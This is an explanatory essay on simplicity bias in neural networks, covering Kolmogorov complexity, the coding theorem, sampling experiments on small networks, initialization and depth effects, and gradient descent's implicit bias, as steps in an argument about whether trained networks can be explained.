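# Simplicity bias in neural network training as a reason to expect compressible computations

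## The argument from simplicity bias to explainable networks

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network to compute simple functions far more often than complex ones, both when its parameters are random and after training. Researchers study it mainly because it may explain why networks perform well on data they were not trained on. Some also argue that if training favours simple functions, then what a trained network computes should have a short description, which people should be able to find and use to understand the network. This argument has several steps, and any one of them could fail even if the others hold.

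### Networks, training and the random-label puzzle

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, sums the results, adds a number called its bias (unrelated to simplicity bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice of function changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

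Training sets the network's parameters, starting from random values and using examples such as photographs with correct labels. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all these changes at once, and repeats this many thousands of times.

A network's function is its input-output behaviour, and its mechanism is the steps and internal parts by which it computes that function. Two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms, much as two pupils can give the same answers in multiplication when one works them out and the other has memorised a table. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function the network computes with that setting. Many settings can map to the same function.

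A network generalizes if it does about as well on new examples as on those it trained on. Researchers check this by holding some examples back and comparing the training error, the share of wrong answers on the training examples, with the test error, the share on the held-out examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between the two errors when the learner can choose only from a class of functions too limited to fit arbitrary data. Physicists share the intuition that a good fit is weak evidence for a model that could have fit anything. In a commentary for the University of Oxford, Ard Louis retells a story about Enrico Fermi, who was unimpressed by a calculation of Freeman Dyson's with four free parameters. Fermi recalled John von Neumann's boast that he could fit an elephant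 with four parameters and make its trunk wiggle with a fifth.

Neural networks can fit almost any labels, even random ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network of about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and about 86% on the test images. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again reached 100% on the training images but scored just under 10% on the test images, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

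The network did not have a high training error on the random labels, so the classical guarantee, which would require it to be unable to fit arbitrary labels, cannot explain the good result on the true labels. The usual methods for restraining a network do not explain that result either, since the network reached 86% without them and only about 89% with them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples that consist of *d* numbers each. For the whole of CIFAR-10, where each image is 3,072 numbers, that is roughly 123,000 parameters, less than a tenth of what their network had.

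A much smaller case shows how many functions training has to choose from. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on functions that take seven bits and return one. They used 64 of the 128 possible inputs for training, which left the other 64 outputs undetermined, so 2<sup>64</sup> functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the training data perfectly. Picking one of these functions at random would do no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The trained networks did far better than chance when the target function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. They are therefore biased towards a tiny fraction of the functions they could have learned, and the obvious candidate is a bias towards simple ones.

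Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, does not find this behaviour puzzling. Wilson reproduces it with a degree-150 polynomial by penalising higher-degree terms more heavily. The polynomial fits pure noise exactly, yet it draws a sensible curve through orderly data because it uses higher-degree terms only where the data require them. Wilson argues that long-established theorems already connect such a preference for simpler functions to good prediction. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that those theorems give a strong guarantee only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. This disagreement matters less for explainability, because that argument depends on networks arriving at simple functions, whether or not simplicity is the reason they predict well.

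### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

An object's simplicity can be measured by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify it in a stated code. Grünwald (2004) stresses in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that this length is defined only relative to a code. The most general kind of code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, with no limit on how long the program runs.

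The instruction "print 01 five hundred times" produces a sequence of 1,000 alternating bits, and the same instruction with a larger number would produce a million. But for a sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence and prints it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) proves this by counting. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> sequences of this length, but fewer than 2<sup>980</sup> programs shorter than 980 bits, and each program prints at most one sequence. So fewer than one sequence in 2<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million, can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence.

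Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language. For example, someone could design a language in which a single letter stands for those 1,000 coin flips. The values from any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed constant, however long the sequence, so the choice of language hardly matters for very long sequences, but it can matter a good deal for a single object of modest size. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use ordinary compression software, which gives an upper limit. The true value may be lower, and usually nobody can tell by how much.

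The measure also applies to functions, because a function with finitely many inputs can be written as a list of its outputs. Mingard and colleagues write each of their functions on seven-bit inputs as a string of 128 output bits and estimate the string's complexity. The 1,000 alternating bits are the full table of a function that takes a number from 0 to 999 and returns 1 if it is odd. The coin flips are the table of a function that follows no rule. Random labels follow no rule either, so specifying one of ten classes for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces such labels must hold that much information in its parameters.

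### Six premises

With these terms the argument can be set out in full.

1. Most settings of a network's parameters give simple functions.
2. Training keeps this preference.
3. So the function that a trained network has learned has a short description.
4. A network that computes a function with a short description does so by a mechanism with a short description.
5. People can explain a short mechanism.
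6. All this holds for the largest models.

If all six are true, people can in principle explain what the largest trained networks do.

Premise 1 is a claim about the parameter-function map before any training. Researchers can test this claim for small networks by drawing parameters at random and recording which functions result. The probability of each function under such draws is the prior over functions. Premise 2 is necessary because useful networks are found by training, not by random draws. Gradient descent follows a path through the possible parameter settings, which might lead to functions that random draws would rarely find.

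Premise 3 does not follow from the first two alone, because a learner that prefers simplicity ends at a simple function only if one fits the data. No simple function fits random labels, so the same network that finds a good rule for the true labels ends with a long list of exceptions when trained on random ones. Louis makes the general point that networks do no better than random guessing when averaged over all possible functions from bits to bits. The premise therefore assumes that photographs, text and other training data have short descriptions themselves, at least in the respects that the network has to learn.

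Premise 4 infers a simple mechanism from a simple function, but the definition of Kolmogorov complexity doesn't justify that inference. For example, the function that identifies odd numbers has a very short description. A network could compute it by checking the last binary digit, but it could also store a separate answer for each of a thousand inputs and compute the same function on those inputs. Supporting the premise requires evidence about how networks work internally, or a reason to expect training to find the simple mechanism.

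Premise 5 depends mostly on what "short" means. A billion-bit description is short compared with a trillion-bit parameter file, but no person could understand it. Even a program of a few lines can baffle a reader. For premise 6, the clearest measurements of simplicity bias come from networks small enough for researchers to sample their functions, and the largest models differ from those in more than size. Wilson notes that large language models often do not have more parameters than training data, whereas the random-label puzzle arose from networks with far more parameters than data.

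Researchers who regard deep learning as a search for short programs conclude that trained networks are explainable, or something close to that. They think gradient descent finds compact algorithms, built from reusable parts, that account for the data. If they are right, trained networks contain these parts even where current tools fail to find them.

Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist and founder of Wolfram Research, disagrees. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he concludes from experiments with very small learning systems that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results. He argues that many of these are computationally irreducible, meaning nobody can find their outcome with much less work than running them, and that we should therefore not expect a general explanation of how a trained network works.

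### Three meanings of "compressible"

The two camps can talk past each other, because "compressible" has at least three meanings in this debate.

A network can be called compressible because few bits suffice to store its weights or because few bits suffice to state its function. The first sense matters for fitting a model onto a phone, and file size measures it. Premises 1 to 3 require the second. A small file guarantees a short statement of the function because, as Wilson points out, the size of the stored model is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of what it computes, given the architecture. But a network with a large file can also compute a simple function. For example, the function of a network that answers "cat" to every image can be stated in three words. If that network has 1.65 million parameters stored at 32 bits each, they fill about 53 million bits, and compression programs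 may be unable to shrink them.

The remaining meaning is that predicting the output takes less work than running the network. Kolmogorov complexity by definition ignores running time, so a sequence with a short program can still take a long time to compute. Grünwald and Vitányi use the digits of π as an example of a sequence with a very short program, but getting the first billion digits still requires running it. The coin flips, by contrast, have no short description, but anyone with the table can look up the 700th flip immediately.

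Wolfram's denial is mostly about how much computation is needed, while the evidence for simplicity bias is about how many bits are needed to describe a function. Proof of a short description would therefore not by itself refute him. He grants that one can trace every step of a trained network and see that it behaves as it does. But he objects that the trace is as long as the computation, and that there may be no shorter explanation that a person would accept as the reason it works.

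## Why random parameters mostly give simple functions

The main reason to expect random parameters to give mostly simple functions is a theorem about randomly chosen computer programs. If random parameters instead gave all functions about equally often, premise 1 would be false.

### Random typing and the coding theorem

Suppose a monkey types zeros and ones at random. The chance that it types a particular sequence of 1,000 bits is 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>, whether the sequence alternates or looks like coin flips. If the keyboard is instead connected to a computer that runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the alternating sequence becomes far more likely, because the monkey only has to type a program that prints "01" five hundred times. If that program takes 100 bits, the chance is at least 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>. The sequence that looks like coin flips almost certainly has no short program,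 so its chance remains far smaller. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) uses this analogy to explain why simulated evolution keeps producing simple shapes.

The coding theorem of algorithmic information theory makes the picture exact. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly typed program outputs *x*, and let *K*(*x*) be the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*. Then

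2<sup>−*K*(*x*)</sup> ≤ *P*(*x*) ≤ 2<sup>−*K*(*x*) + *c*</sup>

where *c* is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on *x*. The theorem assumes a language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the monkey types any given program of *l* bits with probability 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. The left-hand inequality follows at once, because the shortest program for *x* contributes 2<sup>−*K*(*x*)</sup> on its own. The right-hand one is harder. Many longer programs also output *x*, and their probabilities add up. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that they never raise the total by more than a constant factor. Apart from that factor, an output that is ten bits simpler than another is about a thousand times more likely.

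The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, though. Its proof relies on a machine that can run every possible program, including programs that never stop, and a neural network cannot do this. The constant *c* is also unknown, so for short outputs it could outweigh the effect.

### A bound for ordinary maps

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker result that covers many input–output maps. One of its examples is RNA folding, where the input is a sequence of chemical letters and the output is the pattern in which the molecule bonds to itself. For a neural network, the input is a setting of the parameters and the output is the function the network computes.

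The argument starts with a short program that runs a given map on every input and lists each output with its probability. A standard code can then give an output with probability *P* a codeword of about 1 − log<sub>2</sub> *P* bits, so likely outputs get short codewords. An output that turns up once in 1,024 draws, for example, gets a codeword of about 11 bits. Given the map, the program and the codeword together specify the output, so every likely output has a short description. If the map itself takes few bits to describe, the description stays short even with the map included, so an output with no short description cannot be likely.

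For networks the resulting bound is

*P*(*f*) ≲ 2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) + *b*</sup>

Here *P*(*f*) is the prior probability of the function *f*, and *K*(*f*) now stands for an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. In the experiments below, this estimate mostly comes from a Lempel–Ziv compression method that counts the distinct patterns in the function's table of outputs. The constants *a* > 0 and *b* depend on the map and on how complexity is estimated, but not on *f*. ≲ means "approximately at most".

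Dingle and colleagues estimate *a* by dividing the number of bits needed to index all the outputs by the highest complexity of any output. They set *b* to about zero unless samples suggest another value. Indexing all the functions from seven bits to one takes 128 bits. The highest Lempel–Ziv complexity that Mingard and colleagues observed in a hundred million random tables was 179, so *a* is roughly 0.7.

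The bound applies only if the map meets several conditions. Its description must be short compared with a typical output. It must have many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, since otherwise the probabilities have little room to differ. It must also be nonlinear, and it must not mainly produce outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but in which compression software finds no pattern.

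The map must be simple because a complex map can favour outputs that are not simple. Dingle and colleagues built one map from a 32-by-32 matrix of random numbers. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these favoured outputs were not the simple ones. When they used a matrix with a short description instead, the favoured outputs were simple.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) was the first paper to apply the bound to neural networks, and it argues that networks meet the conditions. Describing the parameter-function map means specifying how to read the list of parameters, put them into the architecture and evaluate the network on every input. That description grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits *n*, while the table of a typical function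 takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> bits, so for large *n* the map is much simpler than its outputs. With seven input bits the table has only 128 bits, and it is not obvious that a network can be described in fewer, so the theory gives no guarantee for the small networks in which researchers can test it best. Valle Pérez and colleagues also concede that the condition about π-like outputs is the least understood.

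Even where the bound applies, it is only an upper limit, and a simple function's probability can be far below it. Mingard and colleagues drew a hundred million random networks with five input bits and never obtained the function that returns 1 when the last two bits are equal, even though its table is simply 1001 repeated eight times. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) showed that outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so random draws can yield such outputs only a limited share of the time, but a particular simple function may still be hard to find.

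The upper bound is also compatible with no bias. At the highest complexity, it falls to about one divided by the number of outputs, which is the probability each output would have if all were equally likely. An even distribution therefore satisfies the bound everywhere. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the theory does not prove that a map is biased, only that any bias will take this form. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) still describes it as an open question which systems show the bias. For neural networks, the case for premise 1 rests on experiments.

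### Sampling networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven input bits and one output bit, for which there are 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possible functions. The network had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 40 ReLUs each, the common kind of neuron that changes negative totals to zero. The researchers checked that this network could express almost all of the functions, then drew its parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

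Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Ranked from most to least common, their probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which the function at rank *r* has a probability proportional to 1/*r*. The formula was 1/(*r* × 128 ln 2), with nothing adjusted to fit the data. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89 and the hundredth about 1 in 8,900. If the law held for every function, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can reveal only the top ten or so.

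All the functions with high probability had low complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of complexity, and the results were similar whether they drew the parameters from a bell curve or evenly from a fixed range.

A sceptic could object that this kind of result is empty, because for any probability distribution over functions, one can design a code that gives the likely functions short codewords and so makes them simple by construction. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes this point, and argues that there is little use or even meaning in treating the network's prior as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. The objection counts against claims that networks have found the one correct form of Occam's razor, but the researchers did not design their complexity measures around the network. They could have found that the common functions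 had long, irregular tables, and they did not.

### Many complex functions, each of them unlikely

The exponential bound limits the probability of each function separately. Dingle and colleagues warn that it does not imply that a random network almost certainly computes a simple function. There are vastly more complex functions than simple ones, so the complex functions may be more likely in total even if a particular simple function is much more likely than a particular complex one.

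To find out whether simple or complex functions dominate, we have to add up the probabilities of all the functions at each level of complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the journal version of their study of seven-bit functions. The neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. They drew the parameters at random a hundred million times and recorded the complexity of the resulting functions.

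The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>. With ordinary initial weights, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so the total probability at each level of complexity is about the same. For example, about a million functions have a complexity of 20 bits and about 10<sup>18</sup> have a complexity of 60 bits, but each 60-bit function is about 10<sup>12</sup> times less likely. Mingard and colleagues found that the distribution over complexity was nearly flat.

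If the distribution were exactly flat from 0 to 128 bits, half of all random networks would compute functions more complex than 64 bits, and only about one in six would compute functions below 20 bits. Most parameter settings would therefore not give very simple functions. But only about one in 2<sup>108</sup> of all possible functions is below 20 bits, so random parameters would produce such functions more than 10<sup>31</sup> times as often as picking functions at random. Premise 1 is therefore true if "simple" means much simpler than a typical function, but false if it means close to the simplest possible.

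A rough calculation shows that a flat distribution is still enough for good predictions when the target is simple. Suppose 64 training labels come from a rule with a complexity of 30 bits. A function unrelated to the rule matches all 64 labels with probability 2<sup>−64</sup>, so the unrelated functions that fit the data have a total prior probability of about 2<sup>−64</sup>, no matter how many unrelated functions there are. The rule has a prior probability of about 2<sup>−37</sup>, which is 2<sup>−30</sup> for its complexity times 2<sup>−7</sup> because the total probability is spread over 128 levels. Among random networks that fit the data, the rule is about 130 million times more common than all the unrelated functions together. Functions that differ from the rule on only a few inputs can also fit the data, so the predictions may not be perfect.

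### Weakening the bias with wide initial weights

The sampling experiments show that networks have a simplicity bias, but they might predict well for some other reason. Earlier researchers could not easily settle this because they had no way to change the bias much. Mingard and colleagues found that they could change it by varying the spread of the initial weights, set by a parameter called σ<sub>*w*</sub>. A larger σ<sub>*w*</sub> makes large positive and negative weights more common.

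In deep tanh networks, this spread determines whether the signals from two different inputs become more or less alike as they pass through the layers. When the spread is small, they become more alike, and after many layers the network responds to all inputs in nearly the same way. Physicists call this the ordered regime. A large spread pushes most neurons to the flat ends of the S-shape, and a small difference between inputs can flip a neuron from one end to the other. The layers then drive similar inputs apart, which is the chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues proved that with infinitely many infinitely wide layers and an unlimited spread, the outputs for different inputs become unrelated. Every function is then equally likely, so there is no simplicity bias.

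ReLU networks have no chaotic regime of this kind, and their simplicity bias barely changes with the spread of the random parameters. Larger weights mostly enlarge a ReLU network's signals without changing their signs, and the sign of the final total decides whether the output is 0 or 1.

Mingard and colleagues mainly compared tanh networks with σ<sub>*w*</sub> = 1, whose prior closely resembles that of ReLU networks, with the same networks at σ<sub>*w*</sub> = 8. The bias is weaker at 8, but they estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10<sup>25</sup> times more likely than the average function. The average probability is only 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>, so even the simplest functions have a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. A hundred million draws would probably miss all of them, and in the experiment no function came up twice. The factor of 10<sup>25</sup> is therefore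 a fairly crude extrapolation from the complexities they observed.

Even such a large factor does not offset the greater number of complex functions. The probability of each function now falls by less than half with each extra bit of complexity, while the number of functions still doubles. The total probability therefore rises exponentially with complexity, so almost every random draw gives a complex function.

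This carried over to learning. Mingard and colleagues repeated the learning test described earlier with both kinds of network, training them on half of the 128 inputs from 1,000 random settings. On simple targets, the networks with σ<sub>*w*</sub> = 8 made considerably more errors. They usually settled on functions more complex than the target, while those with σ<sub>*w*</sub> = 1 most often found a simpler one. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex. In another test, with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the networks with σ<sub>*w*</sub> = 1 found no solution with a complexity above about 70, and those with σ<sub>*w*</sub> = 8 found none below it.

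The rough calculation above explains the difference. At σ<sub>*w*</sub> = 8, even the simplest functions have a prior probability of about 2<sup>−45</sup>, and the probability soon falls to around 2<sup>−64</sup> for a moderately complex rule. That is about the combined probability of the unrelated functions that fit 64 labels by chance. With a bias this weak, the rule no longer stands out among the functions that fit.

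The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prior, because wider initial weights also change the path that gradient descent takes. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the functions that training found using only the prior and how well functions of each complexity fit the data. This is good evidence that the prior causes most of the difference in these small networks, though it doesn't show how closely training follows the prior in other settings.

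### What depth does

The experiments show that stacked layers tend to produce simple functions but don't explain why. *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) gives an exact answer for a machine much simpler than a neural network. The machine has layers of *k* nodes, and each node computes a randomly chosen function of the *k* bits from the layer below. It has no weights and is not trained.

With two input bits and one layer of two nodes below the output node, the machine has three nodes that can each compute any of 16 functions, which makes 4,096 combinations. In 680 of them the machine outputs 1 for every input, and in another 680 it outputs 0 for every input. Each of the other 14 functions arises from only 168 or 216 combinations.

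One can see the cause by adding a layer at the bottom. Let ℓ = 2<sup>*k*</sup> be the number of possible inputs, and suppose the machine outputs 1 for *i* of them. The new layer turns each input into a random one of the ℓ patterns before passing it on. The enlarged machine therefore outputs 1 for any given input with probability *i*/ℓ, and the number of inputs for which it does so is like the number of heads in ℓ tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. The chance of exactly *j* ones is

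(ℓ choose *j*) × (*i*/ℓ)<sup>*j*</sup> × (1 − *i*/ℓ)<sup>ℓ−*j*</sup>

Each further layer repeats the step, so the number of ones drifts up and down at random. If it reaches 0 or ℓ, it stays there, because every later toss gives the same result.

Fink shows that as layers are added, every number of ones from 0 to ℓ fairly quickly becomes about equally likely. Far fewer tables have only a handful of ones than have half ones and half zeros, so each lopsided table becomes far more likely than each balanced one. Fink also shows that the probability concentrates, much more slowly, on the constant functions "true" and "false". With six inputs, each has a probability of 0.1% at 9 layers, 5.6% at 27, 29.9% at 81 and 48.4% at 243.

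*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) describes the first stage as an approach to the probabilities in the coding theorem. A follow-up from June, *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (Fink, 2026), derives the output distribution for any finite width and depth. It suggests that the structure that appears before the collapse may explain why very large networks generalize.

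That suggestion goes well beyond the proof. In Fink's machine, a function counts as simple if its table is mostly zeros or mostly ones, and its probability depends only on its number of ones. Copying the first input bit is therefore as likely as checking whether two bits differ, at 168 combinations each. Real networks favor some balanced functions over others. Mingard and colleagues report that among seven-bit functions with as many ones as zeros, the one whose table is 010101… is much more common than average. They also describe an earlier proof that a single neuron with random weights and no bias term is equally likely to produce any possible number of ones, so part of Fink's effect can arise without depth.

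Depth does not always favour simplicity either. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared ReLU networks with up to eight hidden layers. The first two layers made complex functions more common, probably because the network could now express more of them, and further layers shifted the distribution back towards simple ones. In tanh networks with weights drawn from a wide distribution, adding layers makes the functions more complex, because these networks are chaotic and push inputs apart. Fink's layers are so narrow that they often map two inputs to the same pattern, after which no later layer can separate them. Fink's theorem proves that stacking random parts can produce a simplicity bias by itself, but whether a given network has one depends on whether its layers shrink or amplify small differences between inputs.

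### From seven bits to images

Direct counting is impossible for networks that classify images, because even with two classes there are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to label 1,000 images, too many for any sample to show how common each labelling is. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used a Gaussian process, a formula that gives the probability of any labelling for an infinitely wide network with random parameters. They checked it against ten million draws from a real network with two layers of 784 neurons, using ten images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The formula's probabilities closely matched the frequencies in the draws.

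Next they took 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and drew 250 random parameter settings for a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. They measured a labelling's complexity as the share of images whose label changes when the image changes slightly. The labellings with higher estimated probability were simpler. They also estimated how likely random parameters are to reproduce the labels of 10,000 images from each of three collections. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, which is what we would expect from premise 1 if the true labels follow simpler rules than random ones. But the estimates for large sets of images involve a further approximation, which the ten-image check cannot validate at that scale.

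Mingard and colleagues repeated their intervention on larger tanh networks, with up to ten layers of 200 neurons. They drew 20,000 random parameter settings and measured the complexity of the labels each gave to 1,000 MNIST images. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution again made complex functions much more common. After training on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, networks with more layers, or with initial weights from a wider distribution, made more errors on new images. When the researchers randomised a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, the networks with a stronger simplicity bias had a smaller advantage, as they had on complex seven-bit targets.

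These results fit the small-network account but establish less. For seven-bit functions, Mingard and colleagues could estimate the description length of a whole function, and several measures of complexity agreed. For images, they measured how easily a small change to the input alters the answer, and they knew of no study checking whether different complexity measures agree on MNIST or CIFAR-10. A function that responds smoothly to its inputs may still need a long description. The experiments make it likely that random image networks give unusually smooth functions, but the argument for explainability depends on the stronger claim that these functions have short descriptions.

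The bias also varies with the design of the network. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that most of a network's parameter space gives functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often but not always low. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports that the choice of activation function, the fixed nonlinear function inside each neuron, can change the bias. It also cites evidence that transformers, the design behind current language models, favour simple functions more strongly than LSTMs, an older design for text. Premise 1 therefore depends on the architecture and initial weights, though it mostly holds for the common ones. Mingard and colleagues think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the training algorithm adds on top of this one.

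## What gradient descent adds to the bias

Premise 2 is that training keeps the preference for simple functions found in random networks. Gradient descent could instead weaken that preference or add another. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the common belief that gradient-based training favours solutions that generalize well, even though no term in the loss explicitly rewards them. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias. Two models are simple enough to show where this bias comes from.

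### The solution of smallest norm

Suppose a model with two weights predicts *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and is trained on a single example with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. Any weights with *w*<sub>1</sub> + 2*w*<sub>2</sub> = 5 fit the example, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The model is underdetermined, meaning that infinitely many choices of weights fit the data.

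Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. The second input is twice the first, so every step moves the second weight twice as far as the first. Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 2, and the only fit they can reach is (1, 2). Of all the fits, this one has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), at about 2.2, compared with 3.2 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0).

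The same thing happens with more weights and examples. Each step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction at right angles to all of those inputs. Any other weights that fit the data equal the ones gradient descent finds plus a component in such a direction. That component doesn't change any prediction on the training data, and by Pythagoras it makes the norm larger.

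A small norm keeps the predictions from changing steeply with the inputs, which is one kind of simplicity, but it doesn't guarantee a short description. The fit (5, 0) ignores the second input and is arguably the simpler rule. With a thousand inputs, gradient descent from zero will usually spread weight over all of them, even if a rule that uses one input fits just as well.

The result also depends on starting at zero. From a random start, the component of the weights perpendicular to the training inputs keeps its initial value, so gradient descent ends at the fit nearest the starting point. If the starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the final weights have exactly the same distribution as weights drawn from that Gaussian and kept only if they fit the data. In this model, gradient descent from a random start therefore adds nothing to the bias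 that random draws already have.

### Smooth patterns first

In a very wide network, each parameter needs to move so little during training that the outputs change almost linearly with the parameters. A step that corrects the output for one image also shifts the outputs for others, especially similar ones.

Suppose that for two similar images, an error of 1 on either image moves that image's own output at a rate of 0.505 and the other image's output at 0.495. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, the two effects add up and each error shrinks at a rate of 1. If one output is too low and the other equally too high, the effects nearly cancel, and the errors shrink at a rate of only 0.01. These two patterns of error are called eigendirections. Each shrinks without turning into the other, at a rate λ called its eigenvalue. After *t* steps of size η, the share of the error that remains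 is about

exp(−ηλ*t*)

At η*t* = 5, the shared error (λ = 1) has fallen to exp(−5), or about 0.7% of its initial size. The opposite error (λ = 0.01) is still at exp(−0.05), or about 95%. Reducing the opposite error to 0.7% would take a hundred times as long.

With many images, the patterns that give similar inputs similar answers usually have large eigenvalues, and those that alternate between neighbouring inputs have small ones. The network therefore learns smooth patterns first. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, calls this spectral bias and defines it as the tendency to learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones.

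A network that learns smooth patterns first can still end up with a rough function. If a smooth function fits the labels, the error disappears before the network has learned much else. But when labels are random, similar images often have different labels, so a network that trains until it fits them has to learn rough patterns too.

The data also affect the eigenvalues. A hundred similar images with the same label all push the parameters the same way, so the network learns their shared pattern faster. *Position* raises the possibility that networks favour whatever patterns are most common in the training data, and that nature, or the way people collect data, happens to make simple patterns common. The simplicity bias would then be due more to the data than to the networks.

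### Learning in order of complexity

Experiments on ordinary networks have found a similar order. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They compared these networks with linear classifiers, which check whether a weighted sum of pixel values exceeds a threshold. In one task, the network had to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five.

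When the network first matched the accuracy of the best linear classifier, a single linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have accounted for only 31%. As training continued, the network learned more complex patterns but kept what it shared with the linear classifier, even once it fitted every training image. The result shows only that some linear classifier explains most of the network's early success. Nakkiran and colleagues caution that the network's own function need not be close to linear at that stage.

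*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proposes a formula for how long such learning takes. The formula depends on the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs a network has to combine at once to make progress. If every input is +1 or −1, the function *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> has a leap of 1, because a network can learn to use the three inputs one at a time. The product *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> has a leap of 3, because knowing only one or two of its inputs doesn't help predict the answer.

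They conjecture that a function of a few out of *d* inputs takes about *d*<sup>2</sup> steps to learn if its leap is 1 or 2, and about *d*<sup>leap</sup> steps if its leap is larger. They proved a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, the sum would take about 10,000 steps and the product about a million, even though the product has the shorter formula. Gradient descent can therefore learn functions in a different order from that of their description lengths.

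Language models also start with simple statistics. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines 1,418 snapshots from different points in the training of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It compares the probability each snapshot gave to a word with the word's *n*-gram probability, which is based on how often the word follows the previous *n* − 1 words in the training text. For *n* = 1, this is the word's frequency.

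The models' predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then the statistics of two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. Transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, showed the same pattern. Word frequency, *n*-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities.

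This is good evidence that language models learn in order of complexity, at least as far as five-word sequences. It is weaker evidence that the computation they end up with is compressible. A table of all the five-word sequences in a large collection of text is enormous, and a model can make similar predictions without storing one. The unexplained variation may also include much of what makes the models useful.

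The order of learning also depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, the usual choice for large networks, in two-layer networks trained on artificial data. Gradient descent learned the simpler boundary between the two classes, a straight line, while Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible boundary.

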